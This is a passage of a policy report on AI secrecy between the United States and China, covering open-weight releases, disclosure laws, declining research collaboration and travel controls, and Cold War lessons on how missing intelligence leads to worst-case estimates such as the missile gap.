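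Several leading Chinese companies have published much more of their work than their American competitors. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model and a paper that gave the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing used, about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Alibaba and Moonshot have also released the weights of strong models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that closed models offer only temporary protection and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up.

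Open weights let anyone run and test a model, but they don't show what data went into it. A company can release them and still disclose little about how it made the model or how people use it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open weights, but they scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index, below the average.

This openness has mostly lasted through 2026, with some retreat. DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models in April, and the strongest downloadable models were still Chinese at the end of the year. However, Alibaba had already withheld the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, while continuing to release smaller models. Commercial reasons could explain both choices. A company that is behind gains users and outside improvements by releasing its weights, but has more to lose by doing so as it catches up.

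The Chinese releases are evidence against a full secrecy spiral, since these companies kept publishing while the US government tightened its control over some American research. They are weaker evidence about what Chinese labs have not released. All four participants in METR's spring exercise were American, and no outsiders have examined the internal models of DeepSeek or Alibaba in a comparable way.

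### What the law makes companies disclose

Until recently, American labs decided for themselves what to disclose. When the METR assessment came out, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) noted that most details about the technology and its risks had come from the companies. Two laws now require some disclosure.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, by default every three months. The summaries sent to the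 state are exempt from public records requests.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These grounds cover every reason the labs have given for withholding information. A company must describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The European Union's AI Act requires more technical detail, but most of it goes to officials. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to document each model's architecture, number of parameters, and the data and computing used to train it, much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training content. A rival government therefore learns little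 about methods from either law. The AI Act also exempts AI built solely for military or national security purposes. It generally applies only to models put on the European market, so it largely doesn't cover a model that a lab uses only in-house.

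## US–China research contact: papers, conferences and travel

American and Chinese researchers write papers together, attend the same conferences and sometimes move from one country to the other. This contact lets each side learn things about the other's AI that companies and governments don't publish. Since about 2018, both governments have made this contact harder. Joint papers are the easiest form of contact to count, although counts differ.

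### How many papers the two countries write together

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford's annual AI Index, which counted 9,660 AI papers in 2021 with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That was about five times the number in 2010, and the US–UK total for 2021 was 3,560. South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* presented the US–China figure as a decline, since the total for 2020 had been above 10,000. But the next edition of the AI Index, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), gave a rise of 2.1 percent from 2020 to 2021. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found a rise of about 3 percent. ETO contrasted this with a Japanese government finding that joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021.

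More recent figures are less complete. The 2026 AI Index counts papers by country but has no series for US–China coauthorship. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and described the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), their study found that the US–China partnership peaked in 2019. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, found that collaboration across 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part, also peaked in 2019 and declined through 2024.

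Even so, each country remains the other's main partner. ASPI still ranked the United States as China's largest research partner, and *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarized data in which China was the top AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union. Joint work also continues at the most competitive conferences. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 papers at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) had authors from both countries, up from 134 the year before.

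Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used software to sort English-language papers in OpenAlex, a free database, by title and abstract, and counted about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for 2024. The data Ellis summarized contained only 60,000 for the same year. The AI Index and most other studies assign authors to countries by employer, not citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. A scientist with posts in both countries can therefore produce a "joint" paper alone. If she stops listing the Chinese post because she fears an investigation, the count of joint papers falls even though she still talks to the same people.

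Missing data may matter even more. The AI Index could not assign a country to 39.3 percent of AI papers from 2024, a jump in the unassigned share that its editors attribute to changes in the database. Trends calculated from such records could show a fall in joint papers that never happened.

### Why the share can fall while the count holds

Joint US–China papers at NeurIPS rose by 5 percent between 2024 and 2025, but the total number of papers grew by 18 percent, from 4,497 to 5,290, so the joint share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

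Across all the sciences, China is publishing more papers with foreign coauthors, but they make up a smaller share of its output because that output has grown so much. According to Scientific American, 26.6 percent of Chinese papers in 2018, about 110,000, had foreign coauthors. By 2023 the share had fallen by about 7 percentage points, but China was publishing 759,000 papers a year, nearly twice as many as in 2018. Almost 150,000 of those must have had foreign coauthors. A decline in the share written with Americans accounted for most of the drop.

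The count roughly measures how many people are in touch, and the share indicates how much of a rival's research they are likely to see. If China's research doubles and its number of American coauthors stays the same, American scientists see a smaller part of it, even if no one has broken off contact. China's AI research has grown very fast. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts China at about 36 percent of the world's AI papers in 2025 and the United States at 12 percent.

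ASPI adjusts for growth in research output by dividing two countries' joint papers by the geometric mean of their total outputs (the square root of their product). If two countries publish 1,000 papers each, 100 of them jointly, the intensity of their collaboration is 10 percent. If one country's output then quadruples and the joint papers stay at 100, the intensity drops to 5 percent. By this measure, US–China collaboration in critical technologies has drifted back toward its 2005 level.

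*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares real research links between countries with randomly generated networks in which each country has, on average, as many international papers and partners as in reality. Joint US–China AI papers increased between 2000 and 2021 but fell increasingly short of the number the random networks predicted. In the last five years of that period, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. The gap was already growing in the 2000s, long before either government worried much about AI secrets.

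### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

NeurIPS is the largest of the main AI research conferences, and in 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there. On March 23, 2026, the organizers published a handbook saying they would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. They linked to a government database that, The Transmitter reported, covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The database included Huawei and other large Chinese technology companies.

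Chinese researchers and organizations reacted quickly. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior Chinese researchers had resigned in protest and that the China Computer Federation was urging its members to disengage unless the rule changed. On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential official body, announced that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS and spend the money on domestic meetings, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also said it would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when assessing researchers' work.

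NeurIPS withdrew the rule within four days of publishing it, apologized, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected policy applied only to a narrower sanctions list, but CAST did not change its position. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit papers because their superiors might think it "politically incorrect". CAST and other national bodies also asked the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could compete better with foreign ones. It isn't yet clear how many Chinese researchers stayed away from the 2026 meeting, scheduled for Sydney in December.

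This looks like a small secrecy spiral in that the response outlasted the mistake that caused it, but neither side was hiding AI research. The damage may also fade. In 2019 the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, but it lifted the bar within days and remained a major publisher of Chinese work.

### Chinese exit controls

China has long limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and the heads of state companies, 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, published by the Taiwanese site Newtalk. The controls now also reach private AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The officials worried that the travelers might reveal secrets and that American authorities might detain them as bargaining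 chips. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that senior AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad.

New exit rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on September 15. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that officials may block the exit of anyone who violates the rules on importing and exporting technology, or anyone they judge a danger to "industrial or technological security". They can also bar citizens who break the law abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn how broadly China interprets these terms only after it applied them.

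On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected the government to add more people to its list over time. They described an approval system, not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether the same rule covered all the families.

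Apart from the published exit rules, most of this comes from unnamed sources, and practice seems uneven. *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao (星島日報), cites an executive at a Chinese AI chip company who said that colleagues with access to secrets had faced travel limits for several years. Even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval, he said, but his wife and children could still travel freely. Some of what looks like a new policy in 2026 may therefore be an older practice that has spread.

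Fear of espionage is only one reason for the controls. In December 2025 Meta tried to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion, and Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026 on national security grounds. Bloomberg linked the purchase to officials' growing worry about losing technology and talent. Such acquisitions are ordinary business, and a government might try to prevent one even if it had no military rival. The controls could backfire if ambitious young researchers leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

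Foreigners can still meet Chinese researchers in China. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025. But visitors worry about being detained. Chong cited Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities took into custody in June 2026. The US government says the detention was improper.

### American visas, laboratories and grants

The United States mostly limits who can enter and what the government will fund. A 2020 proclamation by President Trump, which President Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical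 fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Visa trouble already affects conferences, and it was one reason NeurIPS added a Mexico City site to its 2025 meeting in San Diego.

Government laboratories have stricter rules. Since 2019 the Energy Department has forbidden its staff and contractors to join talent-recruitment programs run by China and some other countries. A December 2024 law bars most Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver.

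Most university researchers feel the pressure through their grants. Under a 2022 law, they cannot receive federal research awards if they belong to a "malign" foreign talent program, and their universities must report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from China. In a joint article that UC San Diego summarized, American and Chinese scientists warned that reliable funding for cross-border work was becoming harder to secure. ArcaMax reported that at the end of 2025 Congress was considering sweeping bans on joint research.

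The two governments have also narrowed their own scientific cooperation. When they renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. ASPI notes that the new text drops provisions that encouraged ties between institutions outside government.

Universities are still free to work with most Chinese colleagues on publishable AI research, but the two countries' combined rules can make even a short visit difficult. A senior DeepSeek engineer who wanted to attend a workshop in California might now need the Chinese government's permission to travel as well as a US visa.

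The AI Index found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The figure covers all nationalities, so policy toward China can explain only part of the decline, but it still matters for US–China contact. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* found that most AI scientists who move to either country come from the other, and that they often keep working with colleagues in the country they left. Fewer moves today probably mean fewer joint papers in several years. China also depends less on American training than it once did. Fortune (2026) cites a study in which nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China.

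### What the China Initiative did

The best evidence on the effects of American policy concerns the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It was meant to catch economic spies, but at universities prosecutors mostly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications.

Nature's *China–US research collaborations are in decline* cites a study of more than 113,000 scientists by Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024), which examined the effects of investigations that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. It found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023), found that Chinese researchers with earlier American collaborators turned away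 from American coauthors after 2018, and that the average quality of their papers declined. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. About 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

None of these studies isolates AI. Jia's study covers mostly biomedical research, and frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer Xie's survey. But the studies reach similar findings with different methods, which makes those findings more credible, and AI researchers describe the same fear. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on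 the safe side", although his own research is public. This caution has continued even though the Justice Department closed the program more than four years ago.

### The pandemic and China's own growth

The peak in 2019 came just after the China Initiative began and just before the pandemic, when China closed its borders for almost three years. The pandemic surely prevented some meetings that would have led to papers, but it is a poor explanation for the whole decline. Nature uses a ratio that reaches 100 percent when a country's scientists have no foreign coauthors. China's ratio rose from 72 percent in 2015 to 82 percent in 2022, and the rise began well before the pandemic. Over the same period the American ratio fell from 75 to 70 percent, so American scientists worked more with foreign coauthors even though travel stopped for them too. ASPI's measure kept falling through 2024, after China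 had reopened.

China's growing research capacity explains more of the decline in foreign coauthorship than security rules do. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign coauthors fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022. Psychology saw the largest drop, 17.3 percentage points, while engineering, which has far more military uses, lost only 2.7. If security rules aimed at sensitive fields had caused the decline, the larger drops should have been in fields like engineering. The paper attributes much of the decline to China's rising capacity to do research at home, since scientists with good colleagues nearby need foreign ones less.

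A general fear of working with China could also have affected every field at once. Domestic growth cannot easily explain a change within China's international papers. ASPI found that Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but in little more than a quarter by the time of its study. Chinese scientists were working less with Americans and more with researchers from countries including Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Some of that shift reflects Beijing's efforts to find other partners, and some reflects American pressure. Growth would probably have lowered the US–China share anyway, and politics seems to have made it fall further.

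### What informal contact reveals

Papers mainly report what worked. They seldom mention the failed training runs, the chip shortage that delayed a project or the benchmark that nobody in the laboratory trusts. Researchers do talk about these things over dinner, and their complaints help a rival gauge their capabilities by showing what they find hard, without revealing how they solved anything. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* similarly warns that cutting ties would leave the United States less able to measure itself against Chinese science. Chinese officials seem to value the same information. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they had asked AI executives returning from the United States to report what they had done and whom they had met.

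Contact also helps clear up misunderstandings. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official's statement about AI safety can sound to an American like a statement about national defense. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes unofficial dialogues in which experts from both countries have built personal networks and agreed on a glossary of AI terms. Someone who has worked on such a project can call a counterpart about a strange rumor without waiting for official talks.

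There are good reasons to limit some of this contact. A scientist can explain a one-sentence method over dinner and may not know that an employer or government considers it secret. The benefits of contact may also be shrinking. Most coauthors are academics, who rarely know what the internal models of OpenAI or DeepSeek can do, and people who do know have usually signed agreements not to say. Readers can therefore learn less about the frontier from the 141 joint papers at NeurIPS than they could have from the same number a decade ago, when the leading labs published most of their work.

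Conversation can also make fears worse. In September 1941 Werner Heisenberg, a leader of German nuclear research, visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg's intended message is still disputed, but Bohr came away convinced that Germany was working hard on an atomic bomb. After escaping from Denmark in 1943, Bohr told scientists at Los Alamos about it, and they examined a sketch he linked to Heisenberg's work. Hans Bethe, one of the physicists there, recalled that the sketch showed a reactor, which would have been useless as a bomb.

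## How missing information turns into worst-case estimates

Analysts who know little about a rival still have to tell their government what to prepare for, and they often lean toward the worst case. Some of their reasons for doing so are sound, but others have more to do with their own country than with the rival.

### Why planners prepare for unlikely threats

Overpreparing for a threat usually harms a country much less than underpreparing. Suppose being caught unprepared would mean a loss of 100 units, and preparing for a threat that doesn't exist would mean a loss of 5. If the chance of the threat is p, a planner who does nothing can expect to lose 100 × p, while one who prepares can expect to waste 5 × (1 − p). Preparing is the better choice once p passes 5/105, or about 5 percent, so a planner who is 90 percent sure the threat is imaginary should still prepare.

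In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, US defense secretary Robert McNamara argued that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it.

The calculation leaves out the rival's reaction. If a country's preparations frighten the other side into building weapons it otherwise wouldn't have built, overpreparing does more harm than wasting money. If that raises the loss from 5 to 25, the planner should wait to prepare until the chance of a threat passes 20 percent. But the reaction is much harder to estimate than the spending, so planners can easily set their threshold too low.

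### What silence tells a rival

A rival's silence can be evidence that it has a secret weapons program. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has one. Countries with a program go silent 90 percent of the time, and those without one do so 30 percent of the time, perhaps because their companies fear competitors. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 90 of the 100 with a program go silent, as do 270 of the 900 without one. Since 90 of the 360 silent rivals have a program, silence raises the government's estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent.

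Continued publishing, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Of the 640 rivals that keep publishing, only 10, or about 1.6 percent, have a program. A planner who prepares for any threat with a probability above 5 percent could stop preparing for these rivals.

If countries without a program are also silent with probability 0.9, the government learns nothing from silence. Its suspicion stays at 10 percent, which sounds better than 25, but the rival can no longer lower it by publishing, because countries with and without a program now publish equally rarely. The planner will keep preparing. Secrecy about AI methods is already moving in this direction, since a lab that fears only its competitors withholds much of what a lab with a military secret would.

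In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one. In 1940 Flerov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and Americans had not responded to the discovery. Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet program quoted by Ptak, said this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was on the way.

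When Western physicists began withholding results to keep them from Germany, the change gave Flerov a clue. Stalin also had reports from Soviet spies on British and American work, and these helped bring about the small Soviet program that began in late 1942 and early 1943.

### Judging a rival by oneself

Silence may suggest that a program exists, but it doesn't show how large the program is. Analysts who need to estimate its size often fall back on mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and acts as their own country would.

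American estimates of Soviet bombers in the 1950s relied heavily on assumptions, as the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. In July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bison long-range bombers flying over Moscow, and Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many. The analysts estimated future production from the floor space of the Bison factory, an American formula for how quickly aircraft plants become more efficient, and a second factory that nobody had seen. By 1956, officials estimated that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years, roughly the number that American targeting studies suggested the Soviets would need.

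Economists at the CIA then looked at the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They found planes ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed. The argument was still going on when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. The agencies gave up their large bomber forecasts, but according to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

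Worst-case estimates continued after that mistake. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a Pentagon planning document from the mid-1960s, based one possible Soviet threat on recent American advances that the Soviets might duplicate. It considered this possible within ten years, though not likely, and planned for it.

### The missile gap

The fear that the Soviet Union was far ahead in ICBMs became known as the missile gap. The CIA, the State Department and the armed services jointly assessed Soviet strength in National Intelligence Estimates, in which any agency could record a dissent. An internal CIA review (1970), written by Howard Stoertz in 1968, found that these estimates had grossly exaggerated Soviet prospects. In the worst one, in December 1957, the agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

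Later estimates were lower, but the agencies disagreed about how much lower. The table shows how many ICBM launchers they expected the Soviets to have in mid-1961. The February 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the August 1960 figures from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the June 1961 figures from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

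| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

The CIA later counted four deployed Soviet ICBMs, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives only two for the end of 1960. The agencies' longer-term forecasts were just as wrong. The Soviet Union had 91 launchers in mid-1963, but in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960), the CIA's director had expected about 400 by then, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

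The services' forecasts of Soviet forces matched their own interests. The Air Force flew the American bombers and ran the ICBM program, so a high estimate helped it ask for more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had reason to prefer a low estimate. Their forecasts came closest to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious.

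Contractors also had something to gain. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. A committee investigated and found no support for this claim. Symington still told the president, in *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, that the CIA's figures vastly understated Soviet testing.

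### Reading an empty map

By April 1960, American analysts had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. They confirmed only the known test range and rated none of the others even as probable. A year later, they still had not positively identified a launch site anywhere else.

The agencies read this lack of evidence in opposite ways. In the CIA estimate of June 1961, the head of Air Force intelligence argued that Soviet efforts to hide the missile program showed how important it was. The Army and Navy thought a large program would have left traces, so finding almost none suggested that there were few missiles or none. The State Department's intelligence chief wanted the estimate to include both the most probable force and the largest one the evidence allowed, which he put at 200 launchers. He considered 200 much less likely than 100, but thought policymakers had to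 take it into account. His proposal would at least have kept readers from mistaking the worst case for a forecast.

Soviet secrecy did little to support the Air Force's case that the Soviets had a large missile force. It would have been evidence of a large force only if the Soviets would have been more open about a small one, and they hid almost everything. They would not even name Kapustin Yar, a missile test range that Western newspapers mentioned regularly. They would probably have been just as silent with four launchers as with 200.

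The failed searches were better evidence, because ICBM sites were hard to hide. The missile was so heavy that it needed a railway, and each site needed fuel tanks, assembly buildings and hundreds of construction workers. One CIA analyst estimated that a force of 500 would take hundreds of thousands of workers to build. In the State Department document of August 1960, the Army complained that dismissing such negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The CIA review confirms that the estimators had decided not to treat a lack of firm evidence as a sign that no missiles were there. That was reasonable while American cameras had covered only a small part of the country, because an empty search means little until it has covered most of the likely places.

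### Khrushchev's bluff and the cameras

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exploited what Americans couldn't see. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. But the first Soviet ICBM was so bulky and needed so much ground equipment that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site while they developed better models. Khrushchev later admitted that the missile had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

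According to a footnote in the June 1961 estimate, several senior Soviet officers had said privately that their side exaggerated each success to suggest it had hundreds of ICBMs, and that such claims were "idle talk" for the moment. The estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100.

Better photographs settled the controversy over Soviet ICBMs. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, but they covered little of the territory where ICBMs might be. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. The flights ended for good on May 1, 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers. One of his main targets was Plesetsk, where the few operational missiles were.

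That August the first fully successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They also had reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, who called the missile gap a hoax. The September estimate lowered the count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that included the real number.

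Even then, the Air Force dissented, and Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the agencies had no definitive proof that Siberia wasn't full of ICBMs until another satellite mission late in 1961.

### American secrecy at home

The uncertainty came from Soviet secrecy, but the US government's own secrecy kept the public and Congress from learning how weak the evidence was. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the missing Soviet bombers, so he knew how the earlier estimates had gone wrong. He also saw the U-2 photographs, but he could not mention the flights in public, and according to Kaplan nobody in Congress knew of them. When officials denied that there was a missile gap, Democrats who had heard only the Air Force's figures thought the officials were deluded or dishonest.

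Experts with security clearances were misled too. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's analysts then saw mainly Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and believed this was cautious, because they didn't know that some agencies expected as few as 50. McNamara became defense secretary in January 1961, after a campaign in which the missile gap had been a major issue. He says in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced separate estimates.

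### What the United States built anyway

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara. It had deployed most of the missiles after September 1961, when its analysts knew that the Soviet ICBM force was tiny.

In the same speech, McNamara blamed uncertainty, saying that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He had a case, because satellite photos could show how many launchers the Soviets had but not how many they planned to build. The September 1961 estimate gave no figure beyond mid-1963, and put the rate at which the Soviets could then add launchers at 100 or even 150 a year. A missile program takes years, so Washington had to decide what to build before it could see what Moscow would do.

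But uncertainty doesn't explain why the Americans chose such a high number. The Army and Navy reached low estimates from the same evidence as the Air Force. So did British intelligence, which had much the same evidence and judged the Soviet ICBM program more accurately. The Air Force wanted several thousand ICBMs. By some accounts, White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough, and McNamara replied that Congress would not accept so few.

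Secrecy probably explains the alarm of 1957 to 1961 better than it explains the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It kept anyone from disproving the high estimates. Domestic politics drew attention to those estimates and helped keep the missile program large after the estimates had collapsed.

A similar but smaller dispute arose in the 1960s, when American intelligence could not tell whether a new Soviet defense system, which it called Tallinn, was meant to shoot down aircraft, missiles or both. According to a State Department history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, cited the system as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build an American missile defense. Tallinn turned out to be weak, which later embarrassed the Chiefs. They had wanted the American system anyway, but the uncertainty gave them a better argument for it.

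### Iraq and hidden weakness

Unlike Khrushchev, who hid his weakness by boasting, Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, hid his mainly by being vague. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, kept poor records of it, and then obstructed international inspectors for years. After his capture, Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react.

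In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. A Senate inquiry found that analysts had tended to attribute missing evidence to successful concealment, much as the Air Force had done in 1961. Missing information does not fully explain the war, because inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were finding no such weapons when the Bush administration invaded.

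Both cases suggest that a rival's secrecy may hide how little it has. A government that had fallen behind in AI would have a similar reason to keep its progress secret.

### When estimates are too low

Missing information also leads analysts to underestimate their rivals, as it did before the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that the Soviets might conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950 but would most probably have one in mid-1953, as the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows. The National Security Archive notes that a CIA office repeated the 1953 date in a paper three days before Truman announced the test.

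Poor organization contributed to this failure. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes that office as cut off from nearly all the rest of the defense and foreign policy establishment. Pride could have a similar effect. Kaplan writes that Keith Brewer, the head of naval intelligence, had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and refused for years to believe that the Soviets had matched what he and his colleagues had done. The Navy's distrust of Soviet abilities led it to badly misjudge the Soviet bomb program, but later helped it make a nearly correct estimate of Soviet ICBMs.

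A single estimate could err in both directions. American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs but underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets wanted for use against Europe and Asia. In August 1960 they expected the shorter-range force to level off at 250 launchers, but by September 1961 they had raised that figure to between 350 and 450.

Estimates of Soviet ICBMs eventually became too low as well. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, well above the 514 to 582 in the official estimate of 1965. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Forecasts of AI progress have also erred in both directions. Rivals may doubt even a truthful announcement, as Soviet officials did when the United States said it had given up biological weapons.

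Secrecy therefore widens the range of possible error without always pushing estimates upward. But high and low errors don't cancel out, because an overestimate can start a build-up right away, while an underestimate may only delay one until the rival's success becomes known. Truman's government responded to the Soviet test with a review that included NSC 68, an April 1950 report calling for a huge increase in military spending. The National Security Archive points out that the Soviets had kept their bomb project secret hoping to avoid that kind of response.

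## What each side can see of the other's AI

The less American and Chinese analysts can see of each other's AI, the more they have to rely on worst-case estimates. AI development leaves many traces, including enormous data centers. But the most useful evidence is the test results of a rival's best internal model, which take up almost no space and are easy to hide.

### Chips, buildings and power

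Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Analysts can use sales figures to estimate how many chips a country has and roughly how much computing it could do. These estimates may miss much of the computing available to China. A House committee alleged in November that China obtains advanced chips through smuggling networks as well as legal purchases, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centers abroad.

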